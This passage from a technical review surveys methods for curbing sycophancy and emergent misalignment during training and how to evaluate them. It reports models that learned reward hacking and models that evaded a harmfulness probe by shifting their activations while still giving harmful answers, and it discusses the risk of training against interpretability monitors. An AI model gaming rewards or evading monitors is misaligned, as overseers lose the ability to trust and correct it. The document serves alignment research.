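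Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a drop from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

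Inoculation also reduced sycophancy in supervised training. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, a single fixed prompt lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 5.6, averaged over nine prompts. The effect was much weaker when they drew one of three prompts at random for each example, with a score of 41.1.

Inoculation works differently from preventative steering. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss on malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, as "explaining away" predicts, and moved the push along v only to about zero. Removing the remaining component made no difference to the protection (a score of 1.1 against 1.2). Inoculation also did little against existing malice. Even with a single prompt, it lowered the score of a moderately malicious model by only 4.8 points compared with training without it, while preventative steering lowered it by 28.2.

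Inoculation is the only one of these methods with evidence from reinforcement learning of a production language model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models that learned to cheat for reward. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced the resulting misalignment by 75–90%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes this training as on-policy, meaning that the model learned from answers it had just written. The figure measures how far cheating spread into other bad behaviour, not how much the model cheated.

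#### The trait can return

A model may learn to show the trait only when its input resembles the inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues found that prompts with similar keywords or structure could bring the trait back, and so could prompts that asked for the opposite. In Samyani and colleagues' maths experiment, the model trained with preventative steering showed less of the trait than the inoculated model when both were tested with the inoculation prompt restored. A model inoculated against agreement could therefore pass a test with neutral prompts and still give in to a user who writes "please just back me up on this".

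Inoculation also depends on a prompt that reliably elicits the trait. Riché and colleagues avoid this requirement by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to express the trait. They freeze this adapter and keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. Across nine supervised setups, including some with sycophancy, their adapters achieved the best combinations of suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping a wanted one. But the confidence intervals were wide, and stronger suppression usually weakened the wanted trait too.

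### Side effects on refusals

A vector for sycophancy may also affect when the model refuses a harmful request. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this in three models. They fine-tuned each on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching vector, with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Their main safety measure was the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that the model carried out.

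| Model | Vector | Trait score at 3 (%) | Harmful requests carried out, 0 → 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

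Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%, so much of both traits remained even at the highest coefficient. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of coefficients. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed changes in harmful compliance of up to 85 points.

The hallucination vector made the fine-tuned models refuse far more often, although it reduced hallucination only moderately. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers had made the models refuse less often and that steering counteracted this effect. They did not run the safety tests on the original models, so it isn't clear whether steering restored the original refusal rate or exceeded it.

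For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. The larger Qwen model's compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, but its HarmBench result did not change. Llama complied slightly less often on XSTest but more often on HarmBench. Tang and colleagues call these shifts modest, but a 17-point rise in compliance with unsafe requests would matter to most developers. Each figure comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

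### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach to adding a vector. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They find candidate directions with PCA or an SAE, and a person decides which ones represent the unwanted concept. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the concept, the method replaces an activation h during fine-tuning with

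h′ = h − VVᵀh.

This method applies null-space projection to the policy. Later layers do not receive the removed component, and the gradient loses the same component as it passes back through the projection. The developer switches the projection off after training.

The main test of concept ablation trained models on insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites a roughly tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a sixfold reduction in Mistral-Small-24B. Riché and colleagues compared how well different methods suppress one trait while keeping another that generalises widely, such as answering in French. Concept ablation did less well on average than preventative steering and inoculation prompting. All these tests used supervised fine-tuning.

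Gradient projection is a smaller change. The forward pass stays the same, and the developer removes only the concept's component from the gradient g:

g′ = g − (g · v) v, for a direction v of length 1.

The network can still use the concept in its activations while it learns. Grant and colleagues tested this directly, also with supervised fine-tuning, and found that removing the component barely reduced malice (last row of their gradient table).

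#### Does the model find a way around?

Goodfire predicted this failure in its essay on intentional design, a proposal to let developers choose what a model learns from each example. The essay extends its point about the pirate directions to any concept that the data require, but it reports no experiment. Grant and colleagues' result supports the claim, at least for malice. Some of that paper's authors work at Goodfire.

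The success of concept ablation does not contradict it. Ablation also hides the concept from later layers, which explains part of the difference. But a network could still learn to represent the concept along a new direction, so the training data probably explains more. A model can imitate insecure code by learning a narrow coding habit, without becoming malicious in general. Ablation makes general malice harder to learn but leaves the narrow habit available. But in Goodfire's example, every maths solution is in pirate speech, so a model can't imitate the solutions closely without talking like a pirate.

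Drake and Eberstadt similarly argue that removing a direction works when the concept is a shortcut for learning something else. They found that training perpendicular to a misalignment direction reduced misalignment. As a warning, they cite a run on openly bad medical advice in which steering away from the direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%. But steering away subtracts a fixed amount, while ablation removes whatever component lies along the direction. The single-parameter model predicts the same rise when the subtraction stops after training (the row with ε = −2), so this run provides little evidence about ablation.

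Whether blocking agreement works should depend on whether the model can fit the training data without learning to agree. If the training answers endorse false claims, the model has to learn some form of agreement to imitate them, and blocking one direction will probably fail. If the answers only confirm true claims, as in the maths experiment, a capable enough model can instead learn to work out the answer. Similarly, a policy trained on a reward has a lasting incentive to get around the block if the reward model rewards agreement itself, but much less incentive if agreement merely accompanies helpfulness.

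### What Goodfire has published

According to the essay, algorithms exist for learning the maths without the pirate speech, and Goodfire has found gradient modifications that training has not yet worked around. The essay does not describe these methods or report results. It lists preventative steering, concept ablation and gradient routing among its inspirations.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Goodfire researchers, compares four related methods in more detail: preventative steering, inoculation prompting, filtering the data and subtracting a concept's score from the reward. Its experiments use DPO, so the "reward" they modify is a term in the loss on pairs of answers. None of the four methods selects parts of a gradient as the essay proposes, so readers cannot check Goodfire's selective-learning algorithm from either publication.

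Bhalla and colleagues tested the methods first on artificial traits and then on a realistic dataset, Dolci. They created the traits by altering the training answers for 5% of the prompts to teach a habit, such as avoiding conflict or mentioning goblins. All four methods could reduce such habits, but removing individual tokens worked less well for diffuse ones.

Steering was harder to use on Dolci's own data, where some preferred answers complied with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues wanted the model to refuse more, so they first steered against refusal on the preferred answers, hoping that training would compensate. This worked poorly, and the refusal vector had less effect on the model after training. Adding the refusal vector to the rejected answers worked better, because training was teaching the model to avoid the many refusals among them. They suggest that steering the preferred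 answers pushes the model to counteract the intervention, which resembles the essay's warning about gradient projection.

Sycophancy was also difficult to reduce. Using SAE features, Bhalla and colleagues found a small group of physics prompts for which the preferred answers went along with the user's speculation. The best method reduced this behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B on average, but the reduction was not statistically significant. On general sycophancy tests, the model already scored high before preference training, and DPO changed its score only slightly. Penalising sycophancy returned the score to roughly its earlier level, and larger penalties lowered general accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. They conclude that the data contained too little about sycophancy for any method of this kind to work, and note that a better method would need to reduce deference to false premises while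 preserving politeness and legitimate agreement.

### Giving the trait a removable place

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do not try to stop the network from learning the unwanted behaviour. They control where it learns it, then delete that part. For each training example, the developer supplies a mask m that decides which parts of a layer pass gradients back:

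h_out = m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h).

The function stop(h) returns h but blocks its gradient. The forward pass is therefore unchanged, and the gradient reaches earlier weights only through the parts of h where m is 1.

For language models, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to certain layers, direct the learning from unwanted examples into those neurons, and delete the neurons after training. They then train the model briefly on wanted examples to repair any damage. In the main comparison, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and used the method to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees, which were 20% of the data. When they labelled only some of the unwanted stories, routing worked better than every alternative they tried, including leaving the labelled stories out of training.

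They attribute this to absorption, in which a region that has started to specialise in a behaviour also learns related behaviour from unlabelled examples. In another model, they routed the learning for the token "California" into a single dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

A developer could route the learning from answers that endorse false claims into a small set of neurons, then delete those neurons. Absorption would help with unlabelled endorsements of false claims. But it could also route warranted agreement into the same neurons, particularly if the network represents both kinds of agreement along the same direction, and deleting the neurons would then remove both.

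Cloud and colleagues also tested routing with a scalar reward, using a small network rather than a language model. They trained the network with reinforcement learning to reach two kinds of squares on a grid, Diamond and Ghost, and directed the learning for each into a different module. After they removed the Ghost module, the network headed for Diamond squares, even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

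### What changes with a scalar reward

| Method | Language-model tests | Test with a scalar reward | Test on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | None reported | Yes, supervised |
| Inoculation prompting | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Yes, on misalignment caused by cheating | Yes, supervised |
| Inoculation adapters | Supervised fine-tuning | None reported | Yes, supervised |
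| Concept ablation | Supervised fine-tuning | None reported | Yes, in Riché and colleagues' comparison |
| Gradient projection | Supervised fine-tuning | None reported | None reported |
| Gradient routing | Training from scratch on text | Yes, in a grid world | None reported |

The gap matters because preventative steering may work differently when the model learns from advantages. In the single-parameter model, let aᵢ be 1 if answer i agrees and 0 if it does not, and let p = σ(θ + ε) be the steered model's probability of agreeing. Supervised training moves θ in proportion to Σ(aᵢ − p), so a large enough ε reverses the push. With a scalar reward, the simplest policy-gradient update is instead

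Σ Aᵢ (aᵢ − p) = Σ Aᵢaᵢ.

The term with p disappears because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If the policy generates its answers without the vector and the developer adds the vector only while computing the update, steering does not change the initial push towards agreement.

Steering the policy while it writes the answers changes the expected push, which then contains the factor p(1 − p), as in Shapira and colleagues' formula. Raising p from 50% to 95% reduces this factor from 0.25 to about 0.05, so the push shrinks to about a fifth of its size. But the push does not reverse, and it shrinks just as much when a good reward is teaching the policy to stop endorsing false claims.

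Strong steering also leaves few corrections to learn from. If 95% of the answers to a false claim endorse it, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers contain no correction. Riché and colleagues mention a similar problem with inoculation in reinforcement learning, where the prompt can lead the policy to explore unwanted strategies. A real network has many parameters and may respond differently, so a developer who steers the policy during reinforcement learning should count how often the steered policy still corrects false claims, and lower ε if it rarely does.

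## Testing whether unwanted agreement fell and helpfulness held

A model that contradicts everyone would do well on a test that only counts how often it corrects false claims. The medical experiment with sycophancy probes and several of the steering experiments had this weakness. A better test also counts how often the model still agrees with users who are right.

### The two-condition test

The test has three steps.

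1. Ask the model factual questions without any suggestion, and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask each of these questions twice more, adding "I think the answer is X". X is the correct answer in one version and an incorrect answer in the other.
3. Report how often the model agrees with the suggestion in each case.

Suppose a developer runs this test on a model before and after each of two remedies, with these invented results.

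| Model | Agrees with correct suggestions (%) | Agrees with incorrect suggestions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Remedy A | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Remedy B | 93 | 27 | 66 |

Both remedies reduce agreement with incorrect suggestions by about the same amount. A reduces agreement with correct suggestions just as much, so the gap between the two rates stays at 35 points and the model is no better at telling true claims from false ones. B widens the gap to 66 points, which shows that the model has become better at telling them apart.

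Remedy A could make the model much less accurate in use. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so a model that rejects a false suggestion gives the right one, and suppose users are right 80% of the time. The original model then answers 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84% of questions correctly, compared with 63% under A and 89% under B.

With 500 questions in each condition, the margin of error on each gap is about 5 points, so detecting a small improvement would take more questions.

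### Baseline rates in reward models

The same test works on a reward model, which counts as agreeing with a suggestion when it gives the suggested answer the highest reward. Fein and colleagues measured both rates in their five reward models before any correction.

| Reward model | Agrees with correct suggestions (%) | Agrees with incorrect suggestions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60.2 | 63.3 | −3.1 |
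| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 84.0 | 43.1 | 40.9 |
| AllenAI, 8B | 99.6 | 58.3 | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 89.3 | 30.8 | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 95.9 | 23.7 | 72.2 |

Across the models, agreement with incorrect suggestions ranges from 24% to 63%, and agreement with correct ones from 60% to almost 100%. The gap between the two rates is about the same for AllenAI's model and the smallest Skywork model, although AllenAI's model agrees about 15 points more often with both kinds of suggestion. A developer should therefore report both rates as well as the gap.

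These figures cover only questions that the reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion. Fein and colleagues excluded the others because deferring to the user may be reasonable when a model cannot identify the right answer itself. The rates for correct suggestions therefore cannot be compared with the earlier figures on how often a true suggestion helped, which cover questions the models got wrong. Because the linear correction failed for agreement, other remedies still have to improve on these baseline rates.

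### Choosing and grading the questions

DeBERTa's results show a weakness of this filter. The model failed to confirm 40% of the correct answers it had ranked first. It often does little better than chance, so many of its correct rankings were probably luck, and any change to the prompt could reverse them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter filter, which keeps a question only if the model also answers it correctly when the options are swapped, so a model that always picks the first option would fail.

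The filter can also hide damage. If a remedy makes the model forget some answers and the developer filters each version separately, the questions it can no longer answer drop out of the test. It is safer to test both versions on the questions the original model answered correctly, and to report how many of them the new version still answers correctly without a suggestion.

The test is harder when the incorrect suggestion is plausible, because almost any model would look independent if the suggestion were absurd. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, had a separate language model score the options and used the wrong one with the highest plausibility score.

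Grading needs a category for answers that neither agree nor correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests a model with no suggested answer, with a correct one and with a wrong one, but its judge must label every reply to a wrong answer "agreed" or "corrected", even if the reply is vague. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets the model answer "uncertain" and counts moves from correct to uncertain separately. In the invented example, remedy B's model did not endorse 73% of the false suggestions, but its replies to those could all be corrections, or many could be evasions.

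### What the two conditions leave out

#### Learning from the user

A model that completely ignored users' suggestions would get a perfect score. It can already answer every question in the test correctly, so its answers would match all the correct suggestions and none of the incorrect ones. But it would be much less useful to someone who has information it lacks.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models a suggestion that contradicted their own answer. Half of the time, the suggestion was right and the model was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus appeared far less sycophantic, but it was also less willing to accept well-supported corrections. Sonnet's 98% is not ideal either, because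 the averages include misleading suggestions.

System prompts against sycophancy, and steering in the open models, reduced agreement with trustworthy sources as well as with users. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in each of two open models. Sycophancy fell and general benchmark scores barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources.

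A developer should therefore add questions that the model gets wrong, together with good evidence for the right answer. The evidence needs to be good because an unsupported claim can be true by luck, and a model that rejects it has not necessarily made a mistake. It is also useful to state how often the source has been right before. Agreement should rise with that figure, as it did in these experiments.

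#### Praise and open-ended advice

The test also misses flattery, because a reply such as "What a brilliant idea, but the answer is 6" counts as a correction. Vennemeyer and colleagues score praise separately for this reason.

Many requests for advice have no reference answer to check a reply against. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that definitions based on factual error are too narrow. It counts a reply as sycophantic if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the model moves towards it, and this makes the reply less accurate, less independent in its reasoning or less willing to correct the user where appropriate. Someone has to judge that last condition case by case. A simpler check is to ask the model for feedback on the same piece of work twice, once saying that the user likes it and once saying that they don't, as Papadatos and Freedman did with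 poems. This tests whether the model's verdict depends on the user's opinion, but not whether the verdict is right.

Success on factual questions is only weak evidence of success on these other forms of sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback or excessive validation.

### Ability, safety and later training

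#### General ability

A remedy should leave unrelated skills intact. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty. It then averages each model's results on general knowledge, maths and instruction-following, relative to the original model, and selects the best-behaved version among those that keep at least 95% of the original ability. For harmfulness, it also tests the selected version on separate prompts, which matters because the best score among many versions is partly due to luck.

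Standard benchmarks may not reveal whether a model has stopped using its context. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad checked this by replacing the labels in a classification task with arbitrary tokens, so the model had to learn their meanings from examples in the prompt. The altered models could still do this, so their loss of responsiveness was specific to claims about the answer. As a control, they also removed random weights of similar size.

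#### Safety

A developer should test the model on both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Preventative steering, for example, greatly changed compliance with harmful requests but barely changed general knowledge scores.

Reading a sample of the answers can also reveal odd behaviour that isn't visible in the scores. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one model trained against a harmfulness probe interpreted "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A safety score would show only that the answer was harmless. A model could similarly avoid endorsing a false claim by answering a different question.

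#### New forms of pressure

A remedy for sycophancy may work only on the phrasing it was built on. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, sycophancy was higher when the user gave an opinion over several rounds or described the answer than when the user stated it once. The effect of a wrong suggestion also depended on its justification in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which tested three kinds. Two reduced average performance by 11% and 7%. The third, a wrong answer that another model had produced for the same exercise, reduced it by 34%.

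The developer should therefore keep some kinds of pressure out of training and use them only for testing. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad held back new questions, a whole dataset, different wordings, appeals to what the user wants, and objections made after the model has answered. Removing weights reduced sycophancy across these tests more reliably than probes or steering vectors did.

#### Further training

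Developers often keep training a model after applying a remedy, and unwanted agreement may return. Published tests of these remedies appear to stop too early to show whether it does.

To test whether the remedy lasts, a developer could train the original and the treated model further on the maths problems in which users propose only correct answers, then repeat the two-condition test on both. These problems would make a good stress test because models trained on them also learn to confirm wrong answers. If the treated model's gap shrinks to the original's, the remedy did not last. A milder test would use the ordinary data planned for the next stage of training.

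### Measuring both text and activations

When a question has an answer key, the developer can check the model's response against it to see whether the model endorsed a false claim. Open-ended questions require a judge, and a policy trained on that judge's scores may learn to produce answers the judge scores highly, even if they aren't better. Probing the model's activations provides a second measurement, though probes can also be wrong.

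A student project for a Stanford course shows how the two can disagree. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 two-option science questions in which the user always stated the wrong answer. One run rewarded only correctness. Another also subtracted a language model's score for how much the answer deferred to the user. The project then measured how far the activations on 200 new questions lay along a persona vector for sycophancy. A final run also subtracted this measurement from the reward. The table shows changes from the original model.

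| Reward | Correct answers (points) | Judge's deference score (0–100) | Activation along the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 | −3.0 | −0.06 |
| With judge penalty, run 1 | +5.0 | −4.4 | +0.29 |
| With judge penalty, run 2 | +8.0 | −7.5 | +0.22 |
| With judge and activation penalties | +0.5 | −1.7 | −2.76 |

With only the judge penalty, the text seemed less deferential, but the activations seemed to show more sycophancy. With both penalties, the activation measure fell sharply, but the change in the judge's score was not statistically significant. The project gave the two penalties equal weight, but the activation measure could vary much more than the judge's score, so it dominated the reward and was easier for training to lower.

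The project also ran the new answers through the original model to test whether training had changed how the network represented them. For the first run with the judge penalty, the increase was almost the same (+0.32 against +0.29), so the change was in the text. In the final run, the original model showed only 2.01 of the 2.76-point drop. The remaining 0.75 came from changes in how the trained model processed the text. This part earned no reward, because the activation penalty used the original model. A model's representations can therefore change even when the probe runs on a frozen copy.

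These results are tentative. The increases of 0.2 to 0.3 are only about a tenth of the measure's standard deviation, and only the judge-penalty condition had a second run. The project covered one model, one task and one weighting of the penalties. The vector came from open-ended questions that contrast pleasing the user with being honest, whereas the judge checked for deference to a stated belief, so the two may measure different things. The user's suggestion was never correct in training or testing, so a policy could have earned full marks for correctness by always choosing the option the user had not named, which the two-condition test would have detected.

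A developer can score each answer with a text judge and with the old probe, running the probe on both the original model and the trained model. If the two probe scores differ for the same text, the representation has changed, as happened in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments. A new probe, trained on fresh labels from the trained model, then shows whether the concept is still readable. If the text judge and the probe on the original model disagree, people need to read the answers.

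### Interpretability as an independent check

Researchers disagree about whether to use activations in training at all. Some want to keep interpretability tools out of training so that they can still use them later to check whether a model is safe. A commenter on the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* calls this the classic objection to Goodfire's plans.

The worry is that a penalty also favours bad behaviour that the detector misses, which is the evasion described earlier. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of this worry: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique".

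Goodfire plans to select parts of a gradient rather than penalise a detector's output. Critics in online discussions reply that this would help only if the tools found every meaningful part and labelled it correctly. Otherwise, they argue, training would act through the parts that the tools miss or misread. For example, if a tool recognises only open agreement, blocking that part of the gradient could still let the model learn a subtler way to endorse the same claims. The developer would then measure an improvement while users still got false confirmation.

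Goodfire accepts that the tension is real and proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, because they run constantly. A test before release happens only once, so it can use slower methods, including models that answer questions about another network's activations and AI agents that investigate a network at length. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical. It also concedes that tools that share assumptions about how networks represent concepts may miss the same problems, which limits how independent the test can be.

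Others take positions in between. The essay argues for doing the research but leaves open whether the technique would help in training the most advanced models. A commenter in the discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* accepts that some ways of connecting interpretability to a reward make matters worse, but suggests that a better theory could identify good ones.

#### Evidence on each side

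Training can defeat a detector, as the critics argue. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models trained against a fixed probe soon moved their activations to the harmless side of its boundary and kept producing harmful answers. This was a severe test because the training signal passed directly through the probe, so the optimiser could compute exactly how to change the activations. Wong and colleagues found weaker evasion when the probe affected only a scalar reward.

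But models don't always learn to evade the probe. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer and honesty improved. New probes trained afterwards detected both concepts about as well as probes on the original models. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that newly trained probes recovered high accuracy. Probes left out of training remained accurate after probe-based DPO, but probe-based supervised fine-tuning had no such advantage. Goodfire's own evidence is its hallucination experiment, in which the probes still worked on the trained policy.

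These results show that a concept can remain readable after training against a probe, but Goodfire's proposal requires more. Researchers need labelled examples to train a new probe, so they must already know which answers are bad. An independent check before release would have to find problems that nobody has labelled. The new probes also resemble the ones used in training, whereas Goodfire wants to test with a different kind of tool. It reports no trial of such a test.

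Factual agreement would suit such a trial, because the answer key shows whether the behaviour is still there. One team could train several models against a probe for unwanted agreement, including some that learn to evade it. A second team, using different tools and no labels from the first, would try to identify the models that still endorse false claims. The two-condition test would then show which team's readings were right.
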